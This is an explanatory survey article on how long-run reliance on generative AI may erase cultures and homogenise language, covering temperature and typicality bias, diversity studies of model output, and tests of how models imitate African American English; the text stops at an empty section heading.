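# Cultural erasure and linguistic homogenisation from long-run reliance on generative AI

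## What the concern is, and the chain of events it assumes

Hundreds of millions of people use generative AI every week, according to estimates in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, a university news article. They ask it for facts, have it draft letters and essays, and use it to tidy up their own writing. If this continues for decades, a group's dialect, history or outlook may disappear from what people read, or survive there only in little detail (cultural erasure). People who once wrote differently from one another may also come to write alike (linguistic homogenisation). Researchers in linguistics, psychology and computer science have studied parts of this, mostly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. None has followed a generation that grew up with AI, because no such generation exists yet, so the long-run claim has to rest on short-run findings, theory and history.

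### Models, training data and dialects

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots and writing assistants run on such models. The training data, the text from which a model learns, are mostly web pages, books and other digitised writing. During training, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct one more likely. After many such adjustments, those numbers encode detailed statistical patterns of which words tend to follow which. A later stage, post-training, adjusts the model again, often using people's ratings of its answers, so that it gives the kind of answer people prefer.

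Both stages can favour the common over the rare. Suppose that nine writers in ten use one phrase and the tenth uses another. A model that copied these proportions would produce the rarer phrase one time in ten. But developers can make a model's choices more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, or about 98.8 and 1.2 per cent after rescaling, so the model produces the rarer phrase only about one time in eighty. If raters in post-training also prefer the more familiar phrase, the other becomes rarer still. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, a review in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, cite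 evidence that training on human ratings reduces variety of style.

The phrases at risk include those of dialects. A dialect is a variety of a language that a region or group shares, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and usage. A standard variety, such as Standard American English, is the form that schools, publishers and public offices use, and it owes its status to them. Dialect speakers who depart from the standard are following their dialect's rules rather than making mistakes. In African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak, "she be working" means that she works regularly, while "she working" means that she is at work now. A speaker who swaps the two breaks a rule of AAE, and a teacher who corrects both to "she is working" removes the distinction. The World Englishes, established national varieties such as Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English, also have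 their own rules. In Indian English, "please do the needful" is an ordinary way to end an office email. It is also a cultural marker, a word or phrase that signals the writer's community.

### Five steps

The long-run claim assumes five events, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The digitised record is uneven. Some languages, regions and groups fill far more of it than others, and standard varieties fill more of it than dialects. Counts of what the training data contain bear on this, as does the history of schooling and print.
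2. Language models reproduce the unevenness or sharpen it. Researchers test this by giving models the same questions and writing tasks many times over and comparing the output with human text.
3. People who use the models write and learn accordingly. Experiments with writers can show the effect over minutes or days. Surveys and case reports show how people use the systems outside the laboratory and what they notice.
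4. The public record narrows, so that published writing and recorded speech as a whole hold fewer differences than they did. Only archives that span the years before and after 2022 can show that.
5. Later people and later models learn from the narrower record, and the sequence starts again. Historical comparison and mathematical models have to stand in for direct evidence here.

In the USC Dornsife article, Morteza Dehghani, a psychologist and computer scientist at the University of Southern California, describes a feedback loop in which the last event leads back to the first. The more people rely on the systems, the more of their output enters shared knowledge, and the next models train on it. Theorists call two problems that could result model collapse and knowledge collapse. Model collapse is the loss of rare content when developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier ones.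 Knowledge collapse is the narrowing of what a society knows when people rely on easily obtained AI answers that favour common views.

Evidence for one event in the chain is not evidence for the next. A chatbot may describe Lagos badly, but readers who know the city may ignore it. People may accept a program's suggestions in an experiment and then go back to writing as they always did. The best reason to think that some influence lasts comes from *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in unscripted podcast talk after its release. The chain requires this kind of transmission from machine to speaker, but the effect is modest, since picking up "delve" does not make a speaker give up any of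 her own dialect.

Convergence among AI users does not guarantee a narrower public record. If half the population uses an assistant that pulls them all towards one style, and that style is clearly different from anything the other half writes, the spread of styles across the whole population may rise for a time. This is because the record now holds two clusters of styles instead of one. The spread falls only as the other half starts using the assistant too.

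*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name for the general subject, which is culture that machines mediate or generate. The step in the chain that has been observed least is the passage from one generation to the next. Even Sourati and colleagues, who are convinced of the danger, list the long-term effects of sustained use among their open questions and say that the field lacks studies that track people over time.

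### Cultural erasure

One source of the idea of erasure in AI research is the study of older media. In 1978 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman introduced a volume on women in American television, newspapers and magazines with the chapter *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media*. She took the phrase "symbolic annihilation" from the communication researcher George Gerbner, who argued that audiences learn which kinds of people exist and matter from who appears in fiction and who is absent. Tuchman extended the phrase to cover condemnation and trivialisation as well as absence. Women made up 51 per cent of the US population and well over 40 per cent of its workforce, but outside soap operas television showed two men for every woman, and it tended to portray its few working women as less competent than the men around them. Public television, which did not need to attract advertisers, portrayed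 women in much the same way, so Tuchman did not attribute the pattern to commerce alone.

She was also concerned with generations. She assumed that mass media pass a society's heritage from one generation to the next, and feared that outdated portrayals were preparing girls for a world that no longer existed.

*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models describe and recommend the world's cities, adapted the concept from media studies to large language models. It divided the concept into omission, where a culture does not appear, and simplification, where only one side of it is shown. Tuchman's trivialisation fits fairly well under simplification, but her condemnation has no obvious place in either category, because a model could portray a group at length and in detail, yet with contempt.

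Every text leaves things out, however, so a critic needs a way to tell which omissions matter. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-part definition of erasure for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software. The target is the group, language variety, perspective or history that may have been erased. The object of analysis is what the analyst examines, usually a system's output. Base knowledge is the information that the output ought to reflect. Background conditions are the social or historical patterns that it ought not to repeat. The alternative is an output that reflects the same base knowledge but repeats those patterns less. De-emphasis is how the actual output gives the target less weight than the alternative does. A case counts as erasure if an analyst can identify all six.

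For example, a pupil might ask a chatbot for a short account of the war that Germany fought against the Herero and Nama peoples, in what is now Namibia, from 1904 to 1908. The chatbot might give this answer, in which nothing is plainly false: "Unrest broke out in German South West Africa in 1904. After a difficult campaign, order returned by 1908. Many Herero and Nama lost their lives."

The target is the killing of Herero and Nama people and their reasons for fighting, and the object of analysis is the chatbot's three sentences. Since the pupil asked an open question, the base knowledge is the published history of the war, including the order of October 1904 in which the German commander, Lothar von Trotha, threatened to have every Herero in the colony shot, and the camps in which prisoners died. The background conditions are the habits of older colonial histories, which described such wars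 as the return of order and seldom said who did the killing. An alternative of about the same length might read: "Herero and then Nama fighters rose against German rule and the loss of their land. German troops drove Herero families into the desert and held survivors in camps. Tens of thousands died." The de-emphasis comes from the chatbot's wording, since "unrest" leaves out who rose and why, and "lose their lives" leaves out that someone killed them.

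Changing one component can reverse the verdict. If the pupil had pasted in an article about the colony's railways and asked for a summary, the deaths would fall outside the base knowledge, and nobody could fairly fault the chatbot for omitting them. A reader who sees nothing wrong with the older histories would find the original answer merely short. Liu and colleagues hold that any finding of erasure rests on a judgement about what would be better, and they want researchers to state that judgement. Their example compares a news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting" with one in which police officers shot and killed him. They also count other forms of de-emphasis, including false additions, vague labels and a low place in a ranked list.

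Liu and colleagues applied the definition to nine papers on erasure and found that the writers rarely said what a better output would have looked like. One paper measured how likely a model was to complete "I am from" with the name of each country, and compared the results with where the world's English speakers live. It is unclear why the comparison should be with English speakers rather than, say, the model's users. The framework also applies to dialects. If a system works worse for speakers of African American English than for speakers of mainstream American English, it gives them poorer service and, on this account, also denies the legitimacy of their dialect.

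### Linguistic homogenisation

Linguistic homogenisation is a reduction in the differences between how people or groups use language. An analyst has to compare many texts to detect it, but can sometimes find erasure in a single answer. Homogenisation can also occur without erasure. For example, a chatbot might give every pupil the same full and fair account of the Herero war, in the same prose.

The word "diversity" causes much confusion because it can refer to the variety of wording inside one text or to the differences between writers. The two can move in opposite directions. If three people each describe a wet day with three adjectives and then let the same assistant improve the description, each text might use more varied wording while the three texts become more alike.

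| Writer | Own words | After the assistant's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen | dreich, grey, raw | grey, relentless, torrential, dramatic, ominous |
| Kolkata | fierce, sudden, black | sudden, relentless, torrential, dramatic, ominous |
| Atlanta | wild, heavy, loud | wild, relentless, torrential, dramatic, ominous |

Each writer now uses five adjectives instead of three, so each text is richer. But the group as a whole uses seven different adjectives, down from nine, and any two writers share four, up from none. None of them still uses "dreich", a Scots word for dreary weather.

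Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, express between-writer diversity as a single number. They describe each writer by a distribution p, which records the share of that writer's language that each word or construction takes up, and average the distance between distributions over all pairs of n writers:

D = [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σ JS(pᵢ, pⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

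JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two writers' word use. In bits, it ranges from 0 when they use every word at the same rate to 1 when they have no words in common. In the example, D starts at 1. After the edit, four of each writer's five words match every other writer's and add nothing to the distance. The remaining word makes up a fifth of each writer's text and adds 0.2, so D drops to 0.2 even though each writer's vocabulary has grown.

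Real studies show the same split. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas grew more alike because the model had proposed similar things to different people. The distinction also matters in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), in which Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues analysed 14,262 papers, going back to 1982, from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. They found that vocabulary had become more varied and concluded that the prose had not homogenised, but richer vocabulary is compatible with convergence, as the three writers show. It is more telling that the amount of phrasing shared between papers rose from 2021 and was back at its historical level in 2026.

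Researchers often use three measures of how much writers differ from one another. The first is the similarity of text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A rise in the average similarity between pairs of texts suggests that writers are converging. The second is the variance of a style score, which shows how widely texts differ on a feature such as complexity. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) found that this variance fell by 21 to 50 per cent when models polished people's writing, although the core content survived. The third is classifier accuracy, which is how often a program correctly guesses an author's group from the wording. A fall in accuracy suggests that the group's language has become harder to tell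 from that of others.

These measures can give different results for the same texts. If an assistant changes "please do the needful" to "please take the necessary steps", the meaning hardly changes, so the embedding may hardly change either, but a classifier for Indian English loses one of its best clues. A classifier can also still separate two groups well while the members of each group become more alike.

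### Who raises the concern, and who doubts its scale

Sourati and colleagues make the broadest case in a review arguing that models narrow language, perspective and reasoning together. They appeal to John Stuart Mill's view that nobody comes to know a subject without hearing people of every opinion on it. They also address the objection that schools, books and search engines spread uniformity too. Those supplied material that each person had to absorb and adapt, they reply, whereas a language model supplies finished reasoning and sentences, and a few models do so for hundreds of millions of people. How much this difference matters depends on how often people accept the output unchanged. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that a shared standard makes coordination easier, and that promoting one can reduce bias against speakers of nonstandard dialects.

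Jill Walker Rettberg is more concerned with stories than with style. Her example in *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, is *When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town*, a children's book and musical familiar to anyone who grew up in Norway or Denmark after 1955. Three thieves steal food because they are hungry. A kind policeman and the townspeople reform them, and they save the town from a fire. Rettberg connects the tale to the Norwegian justice system's preference for rehabilitation over punishment, and fears that chatbots trained largely on American content will crowd it out with stories whose villains get what they deserve. Her evidence is an anecdote. When she searched in Norwegian for help with installing a tumble dryer, she found pages, apparently machine-translated, about gas dryers, which Norway does not have. This illustrates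 how foreign content can appear in a local language, but it is weaker evidence of a threat to Cardamom Town, because children meet that story at home, in preschool and in a theme park.

Most of the doubts concern the size and timing of the effect. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies of people who create things with AI and found a homogenising effect that was statistically significant but small. Other researchers think the trend predates chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports on classifiers that guess the native language of scientific authors from their English. The native-language signal fell most steeply around 2016, when neural machine translation arrived, and the further shift after language models appeared was smaller and not statistically significant. Kosch and colleagues likewise date the first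 changes in CHI papers to before any author could have used the new tools, and think AI accelerated a long drift. If so, AI is still a cause of convergence, but studies that compare only the years just before and after 2022 will overstate its effect.

*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) disputes the value of what disappears. It accepts that models flatten knowledge within specialised fields, but treats this as a first stage. It argues that flattened knowledge comes in consistent modules, which people can recombine across fields to invent new things if they engage with the technology in the right way. The argument may hold for engineering or medicine, but it has no obvious counterpart for dialects, because a dialect that has merged into the standard variety leaves nothing to recombine.

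## Tests of how varied models' answers are

Researchers ask many language models questions with no single right answer, such as what one can do with a fork or what an essay on the Berlin Wall should contain, and measure how much the answers differ. They want to see whether models merely reproduce the unevenness of the written record or narrow its range further. Variation among models means little by itself, so they compare it with variation among people, among web pages or in the training data.

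### Models compared with people

Early experiments on sameness mostly used only ChatGPT, so they didn't show whether writers could restore variety by each choosing a different chatbot. Wenger and Kenett (2025) tested this in *We're Different, We're the Same* by giving three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. PNAS Nexus published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

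In the Alternative Uses Test, respondents list creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers. In Forward Flow, they start from a word such as "candle" and keep writing down the next word that comes to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Wenger and Kenett recruited 114 people online and, because online workers may use chatbots, dropped 12 who had answered suspiciously fast or failed attention checks. For the main comparison they kept only seven models, each from a different company, so that related models would not inflate the similarity.

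The preprint gives two scores for each test. Originality is how far a respondent's words are in meaning from the prompt, or from one another. Variability is the average distance in meaning between two respondents' answers, so a score near 0 means that respondents gave almost the same answers.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
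| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individual answers from models were slightly more original than people's on two of the tests and less original on Forward Flow. But on all three tests, answers from two rival companies' models were far more alike than answers from two people. Someone who sees only their own results would have no reason to suspect this similarity.

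Models also share habits of phrasing, which could make their answers look more alike than their ideas are. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the gap between models and people shrank but remained (0.708 for models, 0.850 for people). On a larger set of objects, unrelated models were barely more varied (0.445) than five Llama models from Meta (0.441). Telling the models to be imaginative and bold, and promising $200 for the top score, raised their variability on the main test from 0.459 to 0.576. Even telling them to be bland and soulless raised it to 0.492, so some of the sameness may come from the default instruction, "You are a helpful assistant."

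The models in this study date from 2024, and each received a prompt without the conversation history that might make two users' answers differ. Later work still found similar patterns. The Decoder describes a large study by Liwei Jiang's team, which used the term "Artificial Hivemind" for two patterns. One model repeats itself, and different companies' models arrive at the same concepts, sometimes in identical words. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompts meant to steer models away from obvious ideas made individual ideas more novel, but the models' proposals still clustered together and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

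### Claims compared with web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the concern about erasure than a test about uses for a fork. It measures "epistemic diversity", the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers. The study, first circulated as *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, covers 27 models released between November 2022 and August 2025, from OpenAI and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Of its 155 topics, 30 are general, such as democracy, and 125, such as the Soweto uprising and the Tigray War, each belong to one of twelve countries. The researchers put each topic into the same 200 request wordings ("write me an essay about ...") and collected 1.7 million answers.

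A language model then split the answers, three sentences at a time, into 70 million single claims. Software grouped claims with the same meaning, counting two claims as the same if each implied the other. Comparing embeddings is simpler but unsuitable here, because it can rate contradictory sentences as very similar. For example, a sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory and one that denies it score 0.94 out of 1 for similarity.

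The last step turns the groups into one number, the Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to count species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one of them takes up 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, D is about 2.6, so the model is only as varied as one that chooses evenly among two or three claims. Samples of equal size would understate the variety of more varied models, which keep producing new claims for longer. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each model's full range its sample covered, then cut the samples down until they were equally complete.

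By this measure, the answers of every model family except Qwen have become more varied over time. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o from a year earlier. But no model matched a plain web search. The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110 effective claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model. Search was therefore at least 18.7 per cent more diverse, and probably more than that, because the search sample was less complete than the models' samples.

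When Wright and colleagues scored the same answers by average embedding similarity, as Jiang's team had done, search still scored as more varied, but most of the improvement over time disappeared, with GPT-5 among the exceptions. They consider the claim count more sensitive, and for contradictory statements it clearly is. But it gives every new claim equal weight. An extra date adds as much as a rival account of who started a war, and a false claim adds as much as a true one. A model that gives more detail or makes more mistakes will therefore score higher, even if it doesn't offer a wider range of views.

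This bears on their most surprising result, that large models were less diverse than small ones. In their statistical model, medium-sized models have a baseline of about 910 effective claims, while small ones have about 219 more and large ones about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves, but a higher error rate in small models could produce the same pattern. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* reports that larger models score higher on word-association and writing tasks, though the gains shrink as size grows. As in Wenger and Kenett's tests, a model can score well on creativity and still give many users similar answers.

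For eight countries, the researchers also checked which of the models' claims appeared in the English Wikipedia and which in the local-language edition. The English edition was significantly better represented for five countries, and the local edition was not ahead for any. Topics about the United States were better represented than those about any other country. A pupil who asks in English about another country's history is therefore more likely to get the account written by English speakers than the one written by that country's own people. Every request was in English, so the test doesn't show what a Korean speaker would get by asking in Korean. Some of the gap could come from article length, because a longer English article contains more claims to match.

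All of these results describe output, not what readers take from it. The search figure pools 40 pages and the model figure pools answers to 200 requests, and hardly anyone reads that many of either. A person who reads one long chatbot answer may well see more claims than a person who opens the first link and stops. The comparison is more informative about a whole population, whose members together open many different pages or get many answers from the same model. Even then, a count of claims cannot show which ones people notice, believe or remember.

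### Why answers are narrower than the training data

A model that copied the proportions of its training data exactly would be as varied as the data. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, checked this on three families of open models whose training text is public. They took fragments of three to five tokens (words or pieces of words) from the data, had the models add two to four more, and compared the results with the continuations in the original text. Their score, like Wright's, can be read as an effective number of different outcomes. For the OLMo family the results were:

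| Source of the continuation | Effective number | Loss against the data |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | |
| Model, plain sampling | 297.3 | 12% |
| Model, rare words trimmed | 287.3 | 15% |
| Model, always the likeliest word | 218.9 | 35% |

Plain sampling means that software draws each word with exactly the probability the model gives it, so the 12 per cent loss arises in the model itself. The training objective is a plausible cause. A model improves its average score mostly by predicting frequent forms well, and rare forms appear too seldom in the training data for it to learn when to use them. The Pythia and GPT-Neo families lost about 8 per cent under plain sampling. These losses were measured on continuations of only two to four tokens and could be larger or smaller over a whole essay.

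Sampling settings account for the further losses of variety. A common one, nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable next words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Developers use it to remove nonsense, but it also removes unusual but valid words, including dialect words.

Human ratings can narrow the output again. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Of two such answers, raters tended to find the one with more predictable wording more helpful. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang and colleagues call the result "typicality bias". They show that if post-training rewards typical text with weight α, then among answers of equal merit the new probabilities are proportional to the old ones raised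 to a power:

p(new) ∝ p(old)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

β is the strength of a penalty that developers use to keep the model close to its earlier state. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which model supplied the measure of predictability. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which favours common answers just as a lower temperature does.

Suppose people ask a chatbot where a dish comes from. Of the written sources, 60 per cent credit the capital, 30 per cent a port and 10 per cent a mountain village, and raters would find all three answers equally good. Suppose also that the model learns these shares perfectly, that α equals β, so γ is 2, and that a nucleus cut-off of 0.95 is then applied.

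| Stage | Capital | Port | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sources | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After post-training (γ = 2) | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| After the cut-off | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Squaring the shares and rescaling them gives the second row. The capital and the port add up to 98 per cent, which is past the cut-off, so the software never chooses the village. Without the effect of the ratings, the village would have stayed in, because the other two would add up to only 90 per cent. At a milder γ of 1.5, the village would keep just under 5 per cent after post-training, and the cut-off would still remove it. A view found in one source in ten therefore appears in no answers, although nobody has judged it wrong.

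This calculation simplifies real systems, which pick words rather than whole views. The village therefore has several chances to come up in a long answer, and a good answer might name all three places. The calculation fits best when people want one short reply.

Raters may also get too much of the blame for how similar models' answers are. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed models through post-training and found that answers to the same prompt already read like paraphrases after the first stage, in which models learn from sample instructions and answers. The later stages, which include training on preferences, added only a little. The researchers also asked base models, which have had no post-training, for metaphors. With a neutral opening, Llama 3.1 compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure!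 Happy to help." in front, it called time a river in 87 per cent of its completions. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 most often called time a thief, in 85 and 76 per cent of theirs.

In another experiment, Fortier and colleagues trained Llama's base model on about a thousand sample exchanges, including one that described time as a sandwich. The trained model did not use the sandwich metaphor and wrote about rivers 48 per cent of the time. It adopted the sandwich only when the example was repeated five to seven times, whereas a single river example made rivers even more common. The researchers conclude that post-training brings out and strengthens preferences the model already has, rather than creating them. They tested only five metaphors on fairly small models, and did not look for the source of the preferences in the training data. Their result is compatible with typicality bias, since raising probabilities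 to a power greater than 1 can only sharpen an existing preference. But it suggests that replacing the raters would not be enough.

All three base models most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the likeness between rival companies' models to overlapping training data, much of it from web archives such as Common Crawl, and to similar methods at every stage of training.

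### What widens the answers

Raising the temperature has worked poorly as a way to make models' answers more varied. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, cites evidence that it adds incoherence faster than novelty. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that the hidden markers that divide a chat into turns narrow a model's answers, even at high temperatures.

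Developers can instead reward variety during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and software makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, so a good answer that repeats the rest gets a low score. On a benchmark that counts distinct answers to the same prompt, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 5.28 before training, 2.08 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 5.49 after DARLING. With DARLING, the model also won 55.2 per cent of quality comparisons on a standard test, against 48.7 per cent after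 the ordinary method. A larger Llama model's three diversity scores were 2.95, 2.31 and 4.26. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method.

Users can try to get more varied answers by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for five answers with a probability for each, and the prompt can add that every probability should be below 0.10. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and recovered about two thirds of the variety that the base model had before post-training. The gain may not come from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the technique performs about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request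 reached 92.8 per cent coverage, compared with 77.6 per cent for the original version of Zhang's prompt.

A model can give more varied answers without representing more of what people think. When Li and colleagues asked the larger Llama model for one shop to try for a leather wallet, it named Amazon all four times. After training with DARLING, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. The second set is more useful to shoppers, but the reward doesn't measure whether anyone would recommend these shops, or how many people would. The same reward could teach a model to give five origins for the dish, two of them invented.

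Zhang and colleagues compared their results with data from outside the model. When asked directly for a US state, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet produced a distribution close to how often each state appears in a large body of training text. This distribution reflects real information rather than noise, but it reproduces the proportions of the written record, which is uneven. In a second test, models played people being persuaded to give to charity. With the new prompt, the amounts they gave came much closer to what real people had donated. No comparable test shows that either method recovers the range of views that a community holds about its own history.

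Rios-Sialer argues that diversity means nothing until someone states which differences matter and to whom. In his example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a love story about a nurse and by default made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man. A hundred such stories could all share that assumption and still score as varied on most automatic measures because they differ in plot, setting and vocabulary.

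Retrieval is the most plausible way to add views that people actually hold, because the added material comes from pages outside the model. Software searches for documents on the topic and gives the model passages from them before it answers. In the study by Wright and colleagues, this added about 656 effective claims to an average of about 940. Topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China benefited more than those about the other countries, and retrieval helped more when a country's search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers had searched from the United States, which probably favoured countries that American search results cover well. Retrieval therefore reproduces the gaps in its search results, and Wright and colleagues warn that its benefit could vanish if machine-written pages come to fill those results.

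## Tests of how models write and rewrite minority dialects

A model can give varied answers and still write all of them in the standard variety of a language. Researchers have tested how models handle dialects in two situations. When someone asks for text in a dialect, the model may produce a caricature that later readers and later models treat as authentic. When a dialect speaker asks for help with a draft, the model may remove the dialect from it.

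### The rules an imitation has to follow

Much of the grammar of AAE looks like faulty standard English to people who do not speak it, which makes it easy to imitate badly. The best-known case is habitual "be", as in "she be working". Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* describes a 1998 study in which Janice Jackson showed children of about five and six a picture of Elmo eating cookies and another of Cookie Monster ill in bed without any. When she asked "Who be eating cookies?", the children who spoke AAE pointed to Cookie Monster, because he habitually eats them. Children who spoke only Standard American English pointed to Elmo. When she asked the AAE speakers who *is* eating cookies, they too pointed to Elmo.

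An imitator who treats "be" as a substitute for "is" will therefore write sentences like "Elmo be eating a cookie right now", which breaks the rule. The rule also affects which subjects can take "be". According to the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS, an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages, "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical because it describes a pattern across many churches. The same sentence about a single pool is not, because a pool that never moves cannot be there habitually.

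Leaving out "is" and "are", as in "she working", follows a rule too. Speakers almost always keep the verb in "I'm" and "it's", so an imitator who writes "I hungry" has misapplied the rule. In negative concord, several negative words express one negation, so "I don't never have no problems" means that the speaker never has any. "Sue BIN singing", with the stress on "BIN", means that Sue started singing a long time ago and is still singing. Ordinary spelling does not show the stress, so a model that learns from text probably has little chance to learn this marker.

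### How well models imitate AAE

In *Vernacular?*, an early test, Aich, Liu and colleagues (2024) told five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to write in AAE about their beliefs on topics such as law enforcement and marijuana. The models relied on respellings such as "dey" for "they", "aight" for "alright" and "fo sho" for "sure". Someone who thought of AAE as an accent might write it this way. When the researchers supplied transcripts of African Americans giving their opinions on YouTube, the models' opinions shifted towards those in the transcripts, but the models still used stereotyped language, even though the transcripts contained none. The study scored AAE by vocabulary, so it did not measure whether the grammar was right, and its five topics may have invited stereotypes.

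Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted grammatical features instead. Their human material was 272 transcribed interviews with AAE speakers, from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, and about 110,000 tweets whose authors probably used AAE. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (27 billion) and GPT-4o mini each wrote 1,000 imitation interviews and a large set of tweets. Software then looked for seven features: "ain't", habitual "be", negative concord, missing forms of "to be", "done" for completed actions ("I done lost my wallet"), double comparatives ("more happier") and double modals ("might can"). Four of them appeared this often per 10,000 sentences:

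| Feature | Text | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | Interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Ain't" | Interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Habitual "be" | Interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Completed "done" | Interviews | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Negative concord | Tweets | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| "Ain't" | Tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual "be" | Tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
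| Completed "done" | Tweets | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

In the interviews, the models mostly used less AAE grammar than the human speakers did. GPT-4o mini wrote "ain't" about once in 14,000 sentences, while the human speakers said it about once in 117. (The paper's introduction gives Llama's use of habitual "be" as 14 per cent of the human rate, but its counts give 46 per cent.) The models also used AAE features with fewer kinds of grammatical subject. For example, people often said "everybody be", but no model did.

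The interview prompt asked the model to play an African American man or woman from a given city and speak naturally. It did not mention AAE, and many African Americans do not speak it, so some of the shortfall may come from models writing standard English for that character rather than from an inability to write AAE. The tweet prompt asked for AAE by name, and there the models overused some features and underused others. Llama wrote "ain't" more than three times as often as people did and habitual "be" a tenth as often.

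The counts for rare features also deserve some caution. Dunlap and McCoy report that their software was at least 96 per cent accurate on a small hand-checked sample. But habitual "be" occurs in only about 0.3 per cent of the interview sentences, so software that never detected it would still be more than 99 per cent accurate.

Dunlap and McCoy also read ten imitation interviews from each model. The characters tended to come from poor, violent neighbourhoods and single-parent homes, and they escaped through basketball or the army. Some were proud of Black history or mentored younger people. The tone was oddly cheerful, though sentiment scores show this clearly only for GPT-4o mini. On a scale from −1 to +1, the human interviews and tweets averaged 0.135, compared with 0.260 for GPT-4o mini's, 0.160 for Llama's and 0.146 for Gemma's. The researchers compare the result to melodrama, with stock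 characters who overcome hardship and draw a lesson from it.

A model that can recognise AAE does not necessarily write it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini which of five AAE features appeared in each of 100 excerpts from the same corpus of interviews. At its best, Gemini with reasoning found 98 per cent of the features that a linguist had marked, and 85 per cent of its detections were correct. The models then wrote the next turn of each conversation. All of them used less AAE than the interviewees, and Gemini with reasoning, which was the best at recognising AAE, used the least.

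This may be the better behaviour for a chatbot. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers liked chatbots less the more AAE features the chatbots used. The gap matters more when a model writes on someone's behalf, such as when it drafts film dialogue or continues a user's text.

### AAE in the training data

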